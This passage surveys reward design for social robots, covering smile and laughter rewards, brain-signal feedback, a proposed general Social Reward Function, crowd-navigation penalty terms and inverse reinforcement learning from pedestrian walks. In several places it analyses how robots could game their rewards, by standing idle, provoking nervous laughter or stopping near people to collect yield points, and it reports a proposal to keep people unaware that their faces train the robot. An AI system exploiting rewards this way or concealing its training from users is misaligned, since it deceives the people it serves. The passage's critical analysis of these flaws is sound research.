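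A camera and a microphone supplied continuous estimates of the probability that the listener was smiling or laughing. The reward was half the average smile probability plus half the average laughter probability, counted from the punchline onwards because earlier research had found that reactions usually peak just after it. To give laughter more weight, Weber and colleagues averaged its probability only over the moments when the software detected a laugh, but this meant that the reward didn't depend on how long the listener laughed. If the smile average is 0.4 and the laughter probability during a laugh is 0.9, the reward is 0.65 whether the listener laughs briefly or all the way to the end.

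In a study with 24 participants, the learning robot did significantly better than a version that did not learn. Listeners seemed reluctant to revise their first impression of the robot. This makes exploration risky, because the robot tries every category once before it has learned anything about its audience, and a listener who dislikes the opening jokes may keep disliking the robot. Polite or nervous listeners can also produce the same reward as amused ones. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that laughter has many meanings in conversation, but they treat it as an obvious sign of success during a joke.

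Mitsunaga and colleagues' robot used people's bodily signals to judge their comfort rather than their amusement. It adjusted how close it stood, how much it met a person's gaze, how fast it moved and how it timed its movements, and it treated signs of discomfort as evidence against its current settings. It learned by a policy gradient method, which, like COACH, adjusts the policy directly. If people seem more at ease when the robot stands ten centimetres further back, it increases its preferred distance. This method suits distances and speeds, which vary continuously, better than a table of separate actions would.

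Discomfort is also a more specific signal than a missing smile when the robot can change only its distance, gaze and movements. But a person may shift about because their feet hurt, and avoiding discomfort is a modest goal for a companion, since a robot could almost always achieve it by staying on the far side of the room.

### What a face can reveal

All the facial rewards depend on three conditions that can fail separately: the software has to recognize the expression, the expression has to match the feeling, and the robot has to have caused the feeling.

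Recognition errors are the easiest to measure. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, retrained a model for reading faces and tested it on new people. It chose the right label 69% of the time, but mistook disgust for anger in 20% of cases and fear for sadness in 15%. The pictures came from internet searches, and the "right" label was another person's opinion of the face. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the model agreed with human onlookers, not that either had identified what the person in the picture felt.

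Psychologists have long disagreed about how far facial expressions are universal and how far they depend on culture and situation. Kingsford's middle position is that people are born with simple expressions and probably learn the more complicated ones. His examples show why even simple expressions can mislead. An actor can look heartbroken without being so, a comedian may rage as part of the act, and someone enjoying a hard run may look in pain. Human onlookers use the situation to correct their first impression, but a program that receives only the face cannot do this.

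Park and colleagues' data allow a small test of whether facial arousal tracks interest. Children's faces were more animated just before questions they tried to answer than before those they ignored. The difference was statistically significant but tiny across both robot groups (r = 0.095, or about 1% of the variation) and still small in the adaptive group (r = 0.24, or about 6%). Facial arousal therefore only weakly predicted whether a child would respond. An absorbed child may sit still, and the formula would give that child a low arousal score.

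People also differ in how much their faces move. Park and colleagues found that the range varied widely between children, so they set the four arousal levels from each child's own first session. Gordon and colleagues had used the same cut-offs for everyone. With fixed cut-offs, a reserved child may rarely leave the middle category, which makes it hard for the robot to tell that child's moods apart. Constant smiling is less of a problem when a robot learns a separate policy for each person, because someone who smiles at everything rewards every action equally.

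Adjusting children's expressions to the same range cannot remove differences in what those expressions mean. If one child frowns when annoyed and another when concentrating, the robot would still interrupt the second child's concentration. It would have to learn what a frown means for each child.

### Learning what reactions mean

EMPATHIC, a framework that Cui and colleagues published in 2021, trains a model to estimate task reward from people's reactions, rather than relying on a fixed rule that smiles are good. A robot can then use these estimates as its reward. If people frown while watching a robot do well, the model can learn to associate frowns with high reward. It does not need to identify the emotion behind a reaction.

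However, the model needs training examples in which the task reward is known. An experimenter can supply these for a game with points, but a greeting or a consoling remark has no score to compare reactions with. A designer would have to train the model on a game and hope that people react to bad manners as they react to lost points. People may well feel like grimacing at both a bad joke and a dropped egg, but a polite person will hide their reaction to the joke.

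Interaction-grounded learning is meant to work without known rewards. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), written by researchers who developed a version of the method, explains it with a newly adopted dog called Lassie. Her owner can't ask what she likes but can watch how she reacts. A program using the method jointly learns a decoder, which estimates from a reaction whether the dog was pleased, and a policy, which chooses actions that the decoder predicts will please her.

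The program can do this only if random actions rarely please the dog and her reactions depend consistently on whether she is pleased. Signs of pleasure will then be rare, so the program gives no reward for common reactions, such as barking, and looks for actions that produce uncommon ones. But if Lassie trembles only when the neighbour's lawnmower frightens her, the program will treat trembling as a sign of pleasure and try to cause more of it. The developers' version, IGL-P, therefore distinguishes good, neutral and bad outcomes, and uses some labelled examples to tell good from bad. It also learns which reactions are rare for each individual, so it can interpret a wagging tail as excitement in a dog and anger in a cat.

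In tests on image recommendations for Windows users, IGL-P received as much positive feedback as Microsoft's hand-designed reward and less negative feedback. On data from Facebook news pages, whose readers use emoji reactions differently, its results were more even across types of reader. Neither test involved a robot, and Tega's pupils might not meet the method's first condition. If children enjoy most of what a furry robot does, delight is common and distress is rare, which is the case that the simpler version got wrong. The labelled examples might prevent that mistake, but whoever labelled them would have to know what the children felt. A recommendation service also has far more data than a tutor. Park and colleagues' robot collected about 423 training examples per child in three months.

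### Brain signals as rewards

People can control their faces, but they have much less control over their brain's response to a mistake. When someone sees a robot do something wrong, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it to train a robot arm to pick up a can and put it down without hitting the objects around it. A neural network estimated the probability p that a stretch of brain activity contained the error response, and the human part of the reward was:

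$$r = 1 - p$$

Under this formula alone, an arm that never moved could earn nearly 1 point at every step because it would make no visible mistakes, at least until the observer began to see idleness as a mistake. Kim and colleagues combined the formula with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. They compared this combination with two alternatives: the same rewards without brain signals, and the same rewards with extra hand-written points for staying close to an ideal path.

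| Reward | Success late in training | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 0.60 |
| With brain signals | 39% | 0.59 |
| With hand-written guidance | 54% | 0.74 |

Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the arm's actual path. The arm succeeded in two out of five attempts with brain signals and never succeeded without them. Kim and colleagues call this comparable to the result with the hand-written reward, a generous description given the gap of 15 percentage points, although results varied greatly between training runs. For most participants, the network classified the signals correctly 70% to 90% of the time, so learning did not require perfect classification.

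The arm was simulated, and it learned from brain signals recorded in an earlier experiment, in which 12 people watched a different robot make mistakes. The program presumably had to replay an error signal when the simulated arm went wrong, so it would have needed its own rule for what counted as wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from feedback as noisy as real brain signals, but not that a person's brain signals would give correct feedback on the arm's movements or on anything social.

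An involuntary brain signal would help a companion robot detect reactions that people hide out of politeness. But an error response indicates that the person noticed a mistake, and a remark can be unwelcome without containing one. The person would also have to wear an electrode cap while interacting with the robot.

### A general reward based on infancy?

Kingsford proposes giving all social robots the same reward, which he calls the Social Reward Function, instead of inventing a new one for each robot. He argues that babies could not learn social behaviour from experience alone in the time they have, so evolution must have given them inborn perceptions and desires to start from. A robot without these would need far too much data, because it would have to learn what evolution provided as well as what a child learns. But if its designers specified more than these inborn traits, the robot would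 be limited to their idea of good behaviour. He concludes that the best reward should imitate what people are born with and leave the rest to learning.

To identify inborn abilities, Kingsford looks for those that appear in infancy or across cultures. His list of components has simple facial expressions, emotion in the voice, touch, and interaction itself, on the principle that company is better than no company, other things being equal. He left touch out of the first version because some robots invite more touching than others, whatever their manners. The main formula combines the face and the voice:

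$$r = k_F\, \mathbf{w}_F \cdot \mathbf{x}_F + k_S\, \mathbf{w}_S \cdot \mathbf{x}_S$$

Here x_F and x_S list the strengths of several emotions, estimated from the face and from speech respectively. The weights w set how good or bad each emotion is, and the numbers k set how much the face counts relative to the voice.

Kingsford tested the function on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube interviews, debates, hearings and scenes of people crying. Each clip had a human label from −2 to +2 for how much reward a robot would deserve for causing the scene. The function's scores correlated with these labels at 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The function usually distinguished good scenes from bad ones, but often scored neutral scenes as negative because it misclassified intensity as fear or anger. A robot trained on it might therefore learn to cut short a lively conversation.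 Covid-19 restrictions prevented an experiment with robots, so Kingsford did not test whether a robot can learn good manners from the function.

The evolutionary argument is weakest at the step from perception to reward. The psychological findings behind it concern what infants can detect, such as faces, eyes, movement and emotional voices. They don't determine how many points a robot should lose for a sad face. Kingsford describes the weights as design parameters, so the designer still has to choose them. The claim that the function is independent of culture is also hard to reconcile with its training data, because the speech models learned largely from a few dozen actors, most of them speaking English in a studio. In his tests, these models identified only about a third of the emotions correctly, although including them improved the correlation slightly.

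Kingsford raises the objection that unpleasant experiences, such as exercise and argument, are often good for people. He replies that a robot maximizing its return will accept a grimace now if it leads to enough happiness later. This could work in principle, but the robot must still be present to see the benefit, connect it with what it did, and not discount it too heavily. If a tutor robot takes one step a minute with a discount factor of 0.99, a smile eight hours later is worth less than a hundredth of a smile now. A child's satisfaction at reading a first book alone, months after a difficult lesson, would be worth practically nothing.

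He also warns that a robot might raise its score by constantly surprising people or making them laugh nervously. He suggests training opponents to search for such loopholes, but leaves this to future work. He wants to use the same function as a standard test for comparing robots, so a robot that exploited these loopholes would score well on the test too. A related danger is that systems may encourage engagement at people's expense.

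For a robot that serves several people, Kingsford would apply a curve to each person's total before adding the totals. Extra happiness would count for less the happier someone already was, and extra misery would count for more. This is a compromise between adding up everyone's scores and looking only at the worst-off person, but society would have to agree on the shape of the curve. He also thinks people should not know that their reactions are training the machine, because they would change their expressions if they did. A companion robot in a care home could meet that condition only if its operators kept residents from knowing what it was learning from their faces.

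## Robots in crowds with hand-written rewards

A delivery robot in a hospital corridor passes most people within seconds, too quickly for them to rate it, praise it or show much facial reaction. Designers of such robots usually write the reward function themselves, using quantities that a simulator can compute, such as the robot's distance from its goal and from the nearest person. They then train the robot in simulated crowds, where even thousands of collisions injure no one.

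### Points for arriving, penalties for coming close

JESSI, the system described in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, steers a wheeled robot using a laser scanner. The main part of its reward is typical of the field:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for reaching the goal} \\ -0.5 & \text{for hitting a person} \\ -0.05 & \text{for hitting an obstacle} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - d)\,\Delta t & \text{if the nearest person is less than 0.2 m away} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

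Here d is the gap in metres between the robot's edge and the nearest person, and Δt is the length of a step, 0.25 seconds. The robot begins to lose points when the gap falls below 0.2 metres, the discomfort distance. Two smaller terms reward progress towards the goal and penalise sharp turning. The JESSI paper traces the main part of the reward to two influential programs, CADRL (2017) and SARL (2019). CADRL learned to avoid one person at a time, and SARL added a way to weigh the importance of each person nearby. The reward has kept the same form since then, though the neural networks have changed a great deal.

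A JESSI robot loses very little for briefly passing close to a person. If it spends one second 10 centimetres away from someone, it loses 0.0125 points in each of four steps, or 0.05 points in total, which is a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Even a robot that almost touches someone loses only 0.1 points a second, so it would take five seconds to lose as much as it would by hitting them.

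*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* uses the same three reward terms with different weights. Its robot gets 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 20 for a collision, and loses 10 × (0.25 − d) points per step when its distance d from a person is less than 0.25 metres. At 0.1 metres, it loses 1.5 points per step, or 15% of the goal reward, compared with 1.25% for JESSI. H2INT's robot also gets no reward for progress while it is within 0.25 metres of someone, which removes the immediate incentive to push through.

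### How close is too close?

Robot designers borrow from proxemics, the study of how people perceive and regulate the space between them. The usual reference is Edward Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), from which they take four zones around a person: intimate, personal, social and public. These zones describe how people use space with each other, but designers still have to decide how many points a robot should lose for entering one.

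Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, cite studies of proxemics for their choice of 1.2 metres as the ideal distance between a walking humanoid and a person. Their reward for distance is

$$r = 1.5\, e^{-\alpha (d - 1.2)^2}$$

where α sets how quickly the reward falls on either side of 1.2 metres. The robot therefore loses reward by moving too far away as well as by coming too close. As far as this term is concerned, following a stranger at 1.2 metres is better than walking down an empty corridor. Other terms reward the robot for keeping to the speed its operator commands, which should limit the temptation.

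*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) sets the distance at 0.5 metres. Such distances are hard to compare because designers measure them in different ways.

| Reward | Distance | Measured between | Reason given for the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| JESSI | 0.2 m | The robot's edge and the person | None |
| H2INT | 0.25 m | Apparently edges, since a collision occurs at zero | None given with the formula |
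| Vaglio and colleagues | 0.5 m | Centres | None beyond the name "personal space radius" |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.2 m | Not stated | Studies of proxemics |

Measured between centres, Vaglio and colleagues' 0.5 metres is the shortest distance in the table. Their robot has a radius of 0.2 metres and their pedestrians' bodies have a radius of 0.4 metres, so the two touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart. The comfort penalty therefore begins only when the robot is already 10 centimetres inside the circle representing the person's body. The simulator allows this because it counts a collision only when the robot touches a shoe. For bodies of the same size, JESSI's 0.2 metres would put the centres 0.8 metres apart. Wang and colleagues' 1.2 metres would leave a gap of 1.2 metres if measured between surfaces, or 0.6 metres if measured between centres.

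### How much risk the rewards accept

The arithmetic is the same as for the refused handshake. If a robot earns G points for arriving and loses C for a collision, setting off is better than standing still when its chance of success exceeds C/(G + C). If we count only the goal and collision terms, as in the earlier comparison, this threshold is one third for JESSI and two thirds for H2INT, so H2INT looks like the more cautious design.

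Counting the rewards for progress reverses that impression. H2INT's robot earns 4 points for every metre it gets closer to its goal, so a successful trip to a goal 10 metres away is worth about 50 points. A robot that hits someone halfway has earned 20 points for progress and loses 20 for the collision, so it ends with zero, the same as if it had never moved. JESSI gives about 0.03 points per metre, so on the same trip a success totals 1.3 points and a collision halfway totals −0.35.

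| | Goal and collision only | With progress, collision halfway through 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| JESSI | 33% | 21% |
| H2INT | 67% | 0% |

Each percentage is the chance of success above which setting off earns more reward on average than standing still, ignoring discounting and H2INT's small penalty for each step. The percentages don't predict how often the trained robots hit people. H2INT's robot collided in only 1% to 6% of its tests in crowds of 20, because going round a person earns more reward than hitting one. The percentages matter when the robot has no safe way round. In that case, a term that designers added to speed up learning can outweigh the penalty they chose for hitting someone.

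Designers of self-driving cars have to set similar penalties. Knox, who had trained Nexi with praise and criticism, worked with Stone and others on *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a critical analysis of rewards published in driving research. They asked the papers' authors about details of their work. The same precaution is sensible with navigation rewards, because readers cannot work out how much risk a reward allows without knowing which numbers the program used. Vaglio and colleagues' comfort formula divides the robot's speed by a "comfort" speed that is missing from their tables of constants, while their explanation divides it by the maximum speed. Wang and colleagues set a safety distance of 0.8 metres for training but count only distances below 0.6 metres as unsafe in a later test.

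A car designer can compare the accepted risk with accident records. Knox and colleagues, for example, cite a study of accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California. A hospital is unlikely to keep similar records of visitors startled by a robot, so the robot's designer would have no such data for checking the penalty for coming too close.

### Robots that freeze

A robot can avoid every collision by never moving. Trautman and Krause described a less obvious form of this failure in 2010, now known as the freezing robot problem. It affects robots that first predict where each person will walk and then look for a free path. The predictions become less certain the further ahead the robot looks, so the area each person might occupy grows. In a dense crowd, these areas soon cover the whole corridor. Every path then looks dangerous and the robot stops, although people would probably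 have made room for it.

When JESSI was compared with other planners, the one with the best score for keeping its distance often failed to arrive. This planner, DRA-MPPI, estimates the risk of collision along many possible paths. When it became too unsure of people's future positions, all of its paths had a high probability of collision. It ran out of time in 18.5% of tests, but stayed more than half a metre from everyone for 93.5% of the way. JESSI's main version ran out of time in 4% of tests and scored 90.1% for distance, so a designer who looked only at distances would prefer DRA-MPPI.

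A learned policy can freeze because of its reward. If H2INT's robot had only the goal and collision terms and estimated a 60% chance of getting through a gap, its best policy would be to stay still. Progress rewards, time penalties and penalties for late arrival all make waiting less attractive, which is a good reason to include them despite their effect on risk. Designers cannot choose the collision penalty separately from the other terms, because the balance between them determines whether the robot forces its way through or freezes.

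The behaviour of the simulated pedestrians also affects this balance. JESSI's pedestrians cannot perceive the robot during training, so the robot must do all the avoiding. H2INT's pedestrians react to the robot only some of the time, and they become less responsive as the robot improves. In tests where pedestrians responded to visible robots 70% of the time, H2INT's robot reached its goal in 99% of trips, compared with 97% for ORCA, a classical rule-based method. When they responded only 30% of the time, the figures were 94% and 78%, apparently because ORCA relied much more on people getting out of its way.

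The standard reward does not depend on whether the robot or the person moved to avoid a collision. If a woman with a pushchair jumps aside and keeps a gap of 30 centimetres, the robot receives no penalty, just as if it had gone round her. Nishimura and Yonetani addressed part of this problem in 2020 with a reward that penalised a robot both for clearing people from its path too often and for being too passive.

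### Points for giving way

Vaglio and colleagues added a reward for stopping when someone is in front of the robot. The yield zone is a quarter-circle with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred on the robot and facing forwards. The program computes an urgency u, which rises from 0 at the edge of the zone to 1 at the robot's centre:

$$u = \frac{1.5 - d}{1.5}$$

At each step, the robot gains 0.1u points if it is moving at 0.1 metres per second or slower, and loses 0.1u times its speed if it is moving faster. The comfort penalty also grows with speed, and doubles at full speed if the printed explanation is right. A robot that passes someone quickly therefore loses more per step than one that passes slowly at the same distance.

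The yield reward gives a robot a new way to score points by standing still near people. At 75 centimetres from a person's centre, a stationary robot has an urgency of 0.5 and gains 0.05 points per step, or 0.03 after the time penalty of 0.02. Over a full episode of 500 steps (75 seconds), that adds up to 15 points, or 6 after the 9-point penalty for running out of time. One of the training scenarios contains groups of people standing still, so a robot could earn those points by stopping in front of them and facing them. A robot also loses only 3.5 points if a pedestrian walks into it while it is standing still, which is less than it would lose by arriving late.

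The best trained policy did not learn this trick, since it ran out of time in only 0.7% of tests, presumably because reaching the goal was worth more. Vaglio and colleagues warn about a similar weakness in their measure of yielding, which is the proportion of time steps the robot spends stopped when someone is in the zone. A planner called DWA scored 64.5% on this measure, against 32.4% for the new policy, but part of its apparent politeness was freezing, and it failed to arrive in time in 20.1% of tests.

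The effect of the yield reward is less clear, because Vaglio and colleagues do not compare robots trained with and without it. Under the same reward, however, yielding varied more than tenfold depending on the learning algorithm and how pedestrians were represented in training. Robots trained with the same network but three different algorithms yielded 32.4%, 14.8% and 5.2% of the time. Replacing the pedestrians' moving legs with plain circles during training reduced the highest rate from 32.4% to 2.9% and raised collisions for which the robot was responsible from 3.3% to 24.5%.

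### Points from simulated pedestrians

A designer can let each simulated pedestrian score the robot instead of using one discomfort distance for everybody. Flögel, Fischer and colleagues introduced this approach in *Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024), interpreting social cues as a reward that a person would give the robot. Their program combines the scores of everyone within a set radius and adds a separate reward for efficient navigation.

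*SINRL* (Tretter, Flögel and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train a robot controlled by a spiking neural network, in which artificial neurons communicate by brief pulses. Each pedestrian had a preferred speed and a personal radius drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. The robot could not observe the radius and had to infer it from how the pedestrian moved, which is closer to conditions in a real corridor.

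Tretter and colleagues trained their main robot in each of three layouts and tested it in all three, which gives nine comparisons with SARL. Their robot entered people's personal space less often than SARL in eight of the nine, sometimes by a wide margin, but it hit people more often in all nine. After training and testing in the layout with random starting points and goals, for example, it violated personal space 40 times compared with SARL's 72, but collided in 4.45% of trips compared with SARL's 0.2%. Many pedestrians would accept a robot passing too close if it hit them less often.

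The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two robots also differed in their networks and training. A third robot learned from pedestrians' scores with an ordinary neural network. It had fewer violations than SARL in only six of the nine comparisons, and in one of the other three it had 159 to SARL's 100. The new reward may have helped, but much of the advantage seems to come from the network.

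The pedestrians' scores also depend on the designer, who chose the range of personal radii and wrote the rule that turns an intrusion into lost points. The robot learns to adapt to differences between pedestrians, which is useful, but it can adapt only to differences the designer built in.

### Testing the reward on its own

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, came closer to measuring a reward's effect. They trained two existing navigation networks with four versions of the reward that differed only in the social term. One version had no social term, another used Nishimura and Yonetani's distance-based term, and a third penalised the robot for approaching people at speed.

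The fourth version used their own design, based on Hall's zones. Each person has a cost field around them, highest at the centre and fading with distance, and the program calculates how much of it the robot is in. The robot loses points when this cost C rises and gains them when it falls:

$$r = -15\,(C_t - C_{t-1})$$

This term subtracts reward as the robot approaches a person and restores it as the robot moves away, whereas the standard penalty keeps subtracting reward while the robot stays close. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a robot that loses 3 points by approaching someone and regains them ten steps later is only about 0.3 points worse off, compared with the 10 points it earns for reaching the goal. The term gives a learner immediate feedback on whether it is moving towards or away from people, but does little to discourage a trained policy from making a quick close pass.

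Even so, robots trained with it generally kept further from people. The table shows results for one of the two networks in a corridor with 15 pedestrians, averaged over three training runs.

| Social term | Reached the goal | Hit a person | Closest approach | Time within 45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 27% | 0.16 m | 10.9% |
| Distance | 67% | 31% | 0.34 m | 7.9% |
| Closing speed | 59% | 37% | 0.35 m | 6.6% |
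| Change in personal-space cost | 74% | 23% | 0.67 m | 5.5% |

The last row is best in every column. In the row above it, the penalty for closing speed improved the social measures, but the robot hit people more often. Soualhi and colleagues calculated these measures only from successful trips, since collisions cut trips short and would distort the averages. That choice is reasonable, but it excludes the robot's worst encounters. A policy that hit some people but kept well away from everyone else would therefore score very well. With the other network, the same penalty halved collisions in the corridor, from 38% to 19%, so its effect on safety depended on the network.

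Increasing the weight on the new term made the robots keep further away, but when the weight was too high, fewer reached their goals. They tended to avoid narrow gaps that were wide enough to pass through. Soualhi and colleagues describe the weight as a way to trade efficiency against social compliance. Their simulations measure how each setting affects distances and arrivals, but cannot establish which setting people would choose.

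### Would anyone feel more comfortable?

In JESSI's simulator, forces pull pedestrians towards their destinations and push them away from obstacles and each other. These pedestrians have no feelings, so the robot can affect only their position, direction and speed. Measures of comfort therefore have to come from the same geometry as the rewards, and a robot rewarded for keeping its distance will usually do well on a test that measures distance.

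Designers have often made the cost field for personal space longer in front of a moving person, assuming that people mind intrusions there more. Soualhi and colleagues compared such a field with a circular one and got better results with the circular field. With one of their two networks, the robot spent 6.6% of its time within 45 centimetres of people after training with the circular field and 11.7% after training with the longer one. They argue that a circular field gives a smoother signal that is easier to learn from. This may be right, but their main measures of distance are also circular and so may favour that field. With both fields, intrusions happened almost equally often in front of and behind people, so the robots trained with the longer field had not learned to keep clear of people's fronts. If people do mind intrusions in front more, neither field produced the behaviour they want.

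Different measures can also rank the same robots differently. JESSI's main version stayed more than half a metre from people for 90.1% of the journey, compared with 87.6% for a simpler network trained to steer directly from the laser scans. However, the simpler network moved more smoothly, with less than half as much angular jerk, a measure of how abruptly a robot changes its turning. JESSI's designers consider smooth movement socially preferable too, and their measurements do not show whether a passer-by would prefer slightly more distance or a smoother robot.

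Wang and colleagues' evidence of comfort is less direct. They measured how long their humanoid stayed between 0.6 and 1.2 metres from an obstacle, which was 2.2 seconds with their full system and 3.4 seconds with ordinary reward penalties. The obstacles were stationary objects, not people. The humanoid also walked among moving figures in simulation and avoided a real person who suddenly approached from behind, but they report no ratings from anyone. Vaglio and colleagues tested their robot among five or six people walking indoors, and they also report only how it moved.

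Francis and colleagues drew up principles for social navigation that can guide a broader evaluation. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) lists them as safety, comfort, legibility (whether people can tell what the robot intends to do), politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity and appropriateness to the context. Collision rates measure safety fairly directly, and distance and smoothness may partially measure comfort and legibility. All three are poor measures of politeness and context. For example, a robot can keep well away from both people in a conversation and still be rude if it drives between them. Kabir and Mysorewala also find that the field has no standard social measures and that researchers evaluate their robots in different ways, so scores from different papers are often hard to compare.

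Tretter and colleagues cite the same guidelines when they treat simulation as a stage before real-world experiments. Such an experiment on discomfort distance would be simple. People could walk past robots trained with different distances and say which they preferred, and the researchers could check whether those were the robots with the best scores. Soualhi and colleagues leave a study of human preferences to future work. Until someone compares the scores with people's opinions, a higher social navigation score is evidence that a robot keeps further away or turns more gently, but we can only guess whether people are happier to share a corridor with it.

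A robot can learn how far to stay from people instead of relying on a designer's guess. Mitsunaga's robot adjusted its distance according to people's signs of discomfort, and Knox pressed buttons to teach Nexi to stop about 60 centimetres away. Neither method suits a robot that passes hundreds of strangers a day, but the way those strangers walk past each other shows how much room they like to leave.

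## Learning the reward from how pedestrians walk and what people prefer

When pedestrians step aside for each other, their paths show roughly how much extra walking they will accept to avoid coming close. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from choices like these, assuming that people's behaviour roughly maximises it. The designer then doesn't have to set the penalty for a near miss by hand. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned such a function from recordings of people walking and ran it on a robotic wheelchair.

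### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The method starts by describing each recorded encounter with a few numbers, called features. Kretzschmar and colleagues used five for the shape of people's paths:

- the time people took to reach their destinations
- their squared speed, added up over the walk
- their squared acceleration, added up in the same way, because people avoid needless braking and speeding up
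- their closeness to each other, which is 1 divided by the squared distance, added up over time
- their closeness to walls and other obstacles, calculated in the same way

Each feature f has a weight θ, and the weighted sum is the cost of the paths. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The model assumes that the probability of a set of paths x is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

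$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path that scores one point worse than another is about 37% as likely but still possible, so the model can learn from people who don't walk perfectly.

The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to this problem in 2008. Many probability distributions would reproduce the average features in the recordings. Under this principle, we choose the most spread-out one, so that we assume nothing about people's paths beyond those averages.

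To find the weights, the program compares the average of each feature in the recordings with the average the model predicts, and corrects the weight by a fraction η of the difference:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big(\text{predicted average of } f_i - \text{observed average of } f_i\big)$$

If the model's pedestrians come closer to each other than real ones do, closeness becomes more expensive. Learning stops when the averages match.

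Suppose someone is standing in a corridor and walkers can take one of two paths. Both paths keep the walkers beside the person for two seconds.

| Path | Time | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, 1 m from the person | 5 s | 2 × 1/1² = 2 |
| Detour, 2 m from the person | 6 s | 2 × 1/2² = 0.5 |

With both weights at 1, the straight path has a penalty of 7 points and the detour 6.5, and the model predicts that 62% of walkers will take the detour. In the recordings, 80% do. The predicted average closeness is 1.07, but the observed average is 0.8, so the program raises the weight on closeness. The predicted average time is 5.62 seconds, but the observed average is 5.8, so the program lowers the weight on time. After many small corrections, the weights settle at about 1.41 for closeness and 0.73 for time. The detour's penalty is then 1.39 points lower than the straight path's, which makes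 the detour four times as likely, as in the recordings.

Real paths vary continuously, so the program estimates the predicted averages from random samples instead of listing every path. Kretzschmar and colleagues also used a separate set of features and weights to model the choice of passing on the left or right. One of these features can capture a local custom of keeping to one side. Another counts how often someone walks through the middle of a group, which a penalty based only on distance can miss.

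### From recorded walks to a wheelchair

One set of recordings came from four people in a room of about 11 by 8 metres. They had to read and memorise newspaper articles posted at numbered places, which kept their attention off their walking. At a signal, they all moved to the next article and had to avoid each other on the way. An hour of recording produced 81 encounters. The second set contained 71 encounters from 12 minutes at a hotel entrance.

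Kretzschmar and colleagues trained the model on four-fifths of each set and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every encounter had been used for testing. The model predicted people's positions more accurately than the earlier method from Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues in *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, the social force model (in which imaginary forces push pedestrians apart), and a rule-based collision-avoidance method. All four methods were given each person's destination, which a robot in a corridor would have to estimate.

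The experimenters then showed ten people animations of real and computed paths, 40 each, and asked which were human.

| Source of the paths | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Real pedestrians | 79% |
| The new method | 68% |
| The earlier method | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

The new method's lead over the two older methods is statistically significant. The 11-point gap between the new method and real people is based on about 100 judgements of each kind and could be due to chance. The test showed animations of moving figures without a wheelchair, so it measured whether the paths looked human, not whether people would welcome a robot that followed them.

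The program on the wheelchair predicted the paths of the wheelchair and the people around it together, then steered the wheelchair along its path in the most likely combination. It planned ten seconds ahead and replanned five times a second. In one trial, it predicted that a pedestrian would pass an obstacle on one side. When he kept heading for the other side, it changed its plan and the wheelchair gave way. In another trial, two people walking side by side blocked a hallway. The program predicted that they would make room, as people usually do for each other, and the wheelchair got through.

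The experimenters used a simulation to compare the learned policy with a conventional planner that assumed people would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. They had recorded two pedestrians avoiding a third person, and replaced that person with each program in turn.

| Program | Closest approach | Average speed | Time spent blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
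| Planner keeping 0.2 m away | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| Planner keeping 0.8 m away | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The cautious planner froze, while the learned policy kept almost as much distance at twice the speed. However, the planner's speed limit of 0.5 metres per second explains a little of the difference. More importantly, the two pedestrians had been recorded making room for a person, and their movements stayed the same whatever the program did. Kretzschmar and colleagues report no ratings from the people who met the real wheelchair.

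### Many rewards fit the same walks

Other weights would fit the corridor example equally well. Any pair that gives the detour a reward 1.39 points higher than the straight path predicts the observed 80%. But these pairs make different predictions when the situation changes, for example in a second corridor where the detour takes three seconds longer than the straight path instead of one.

| Weight on time | Weight on closeness | Detours, first corridor | Detours, second corridor |
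|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.09 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.73 | 1.41 | 80% | 48% |
| 2 | 2.26 | 80% | 7% |

Maximum entropy determines which distribution of paths to use for the recorded situation, but it does not determine the weights here, because time and closeness always change together. Adding recordings from the second corridor would determine the weights, since only one pair can match both corridors. The remedy is therefore to record people in varied situations, though this doesn't help when two motives always produce the same path. A man may leave a metre of space out of courtesy or because he is afraid of being hit by a swinging bag, and a robot can learn to leave the same space without learning his motive.

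The designer still chooses the features. If none of them distinguishes walking in front of someone from walking behind, no amount of data will teach the robot the difference. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, loosened this restriction by representing the reward with a neural network trained on a large public set of pedestrian recordings. A network can combine its inputs in ways that no designer thought of. But someone still has to choose those inputs, and with a more flexible reward there are more ways to explain the same walks.

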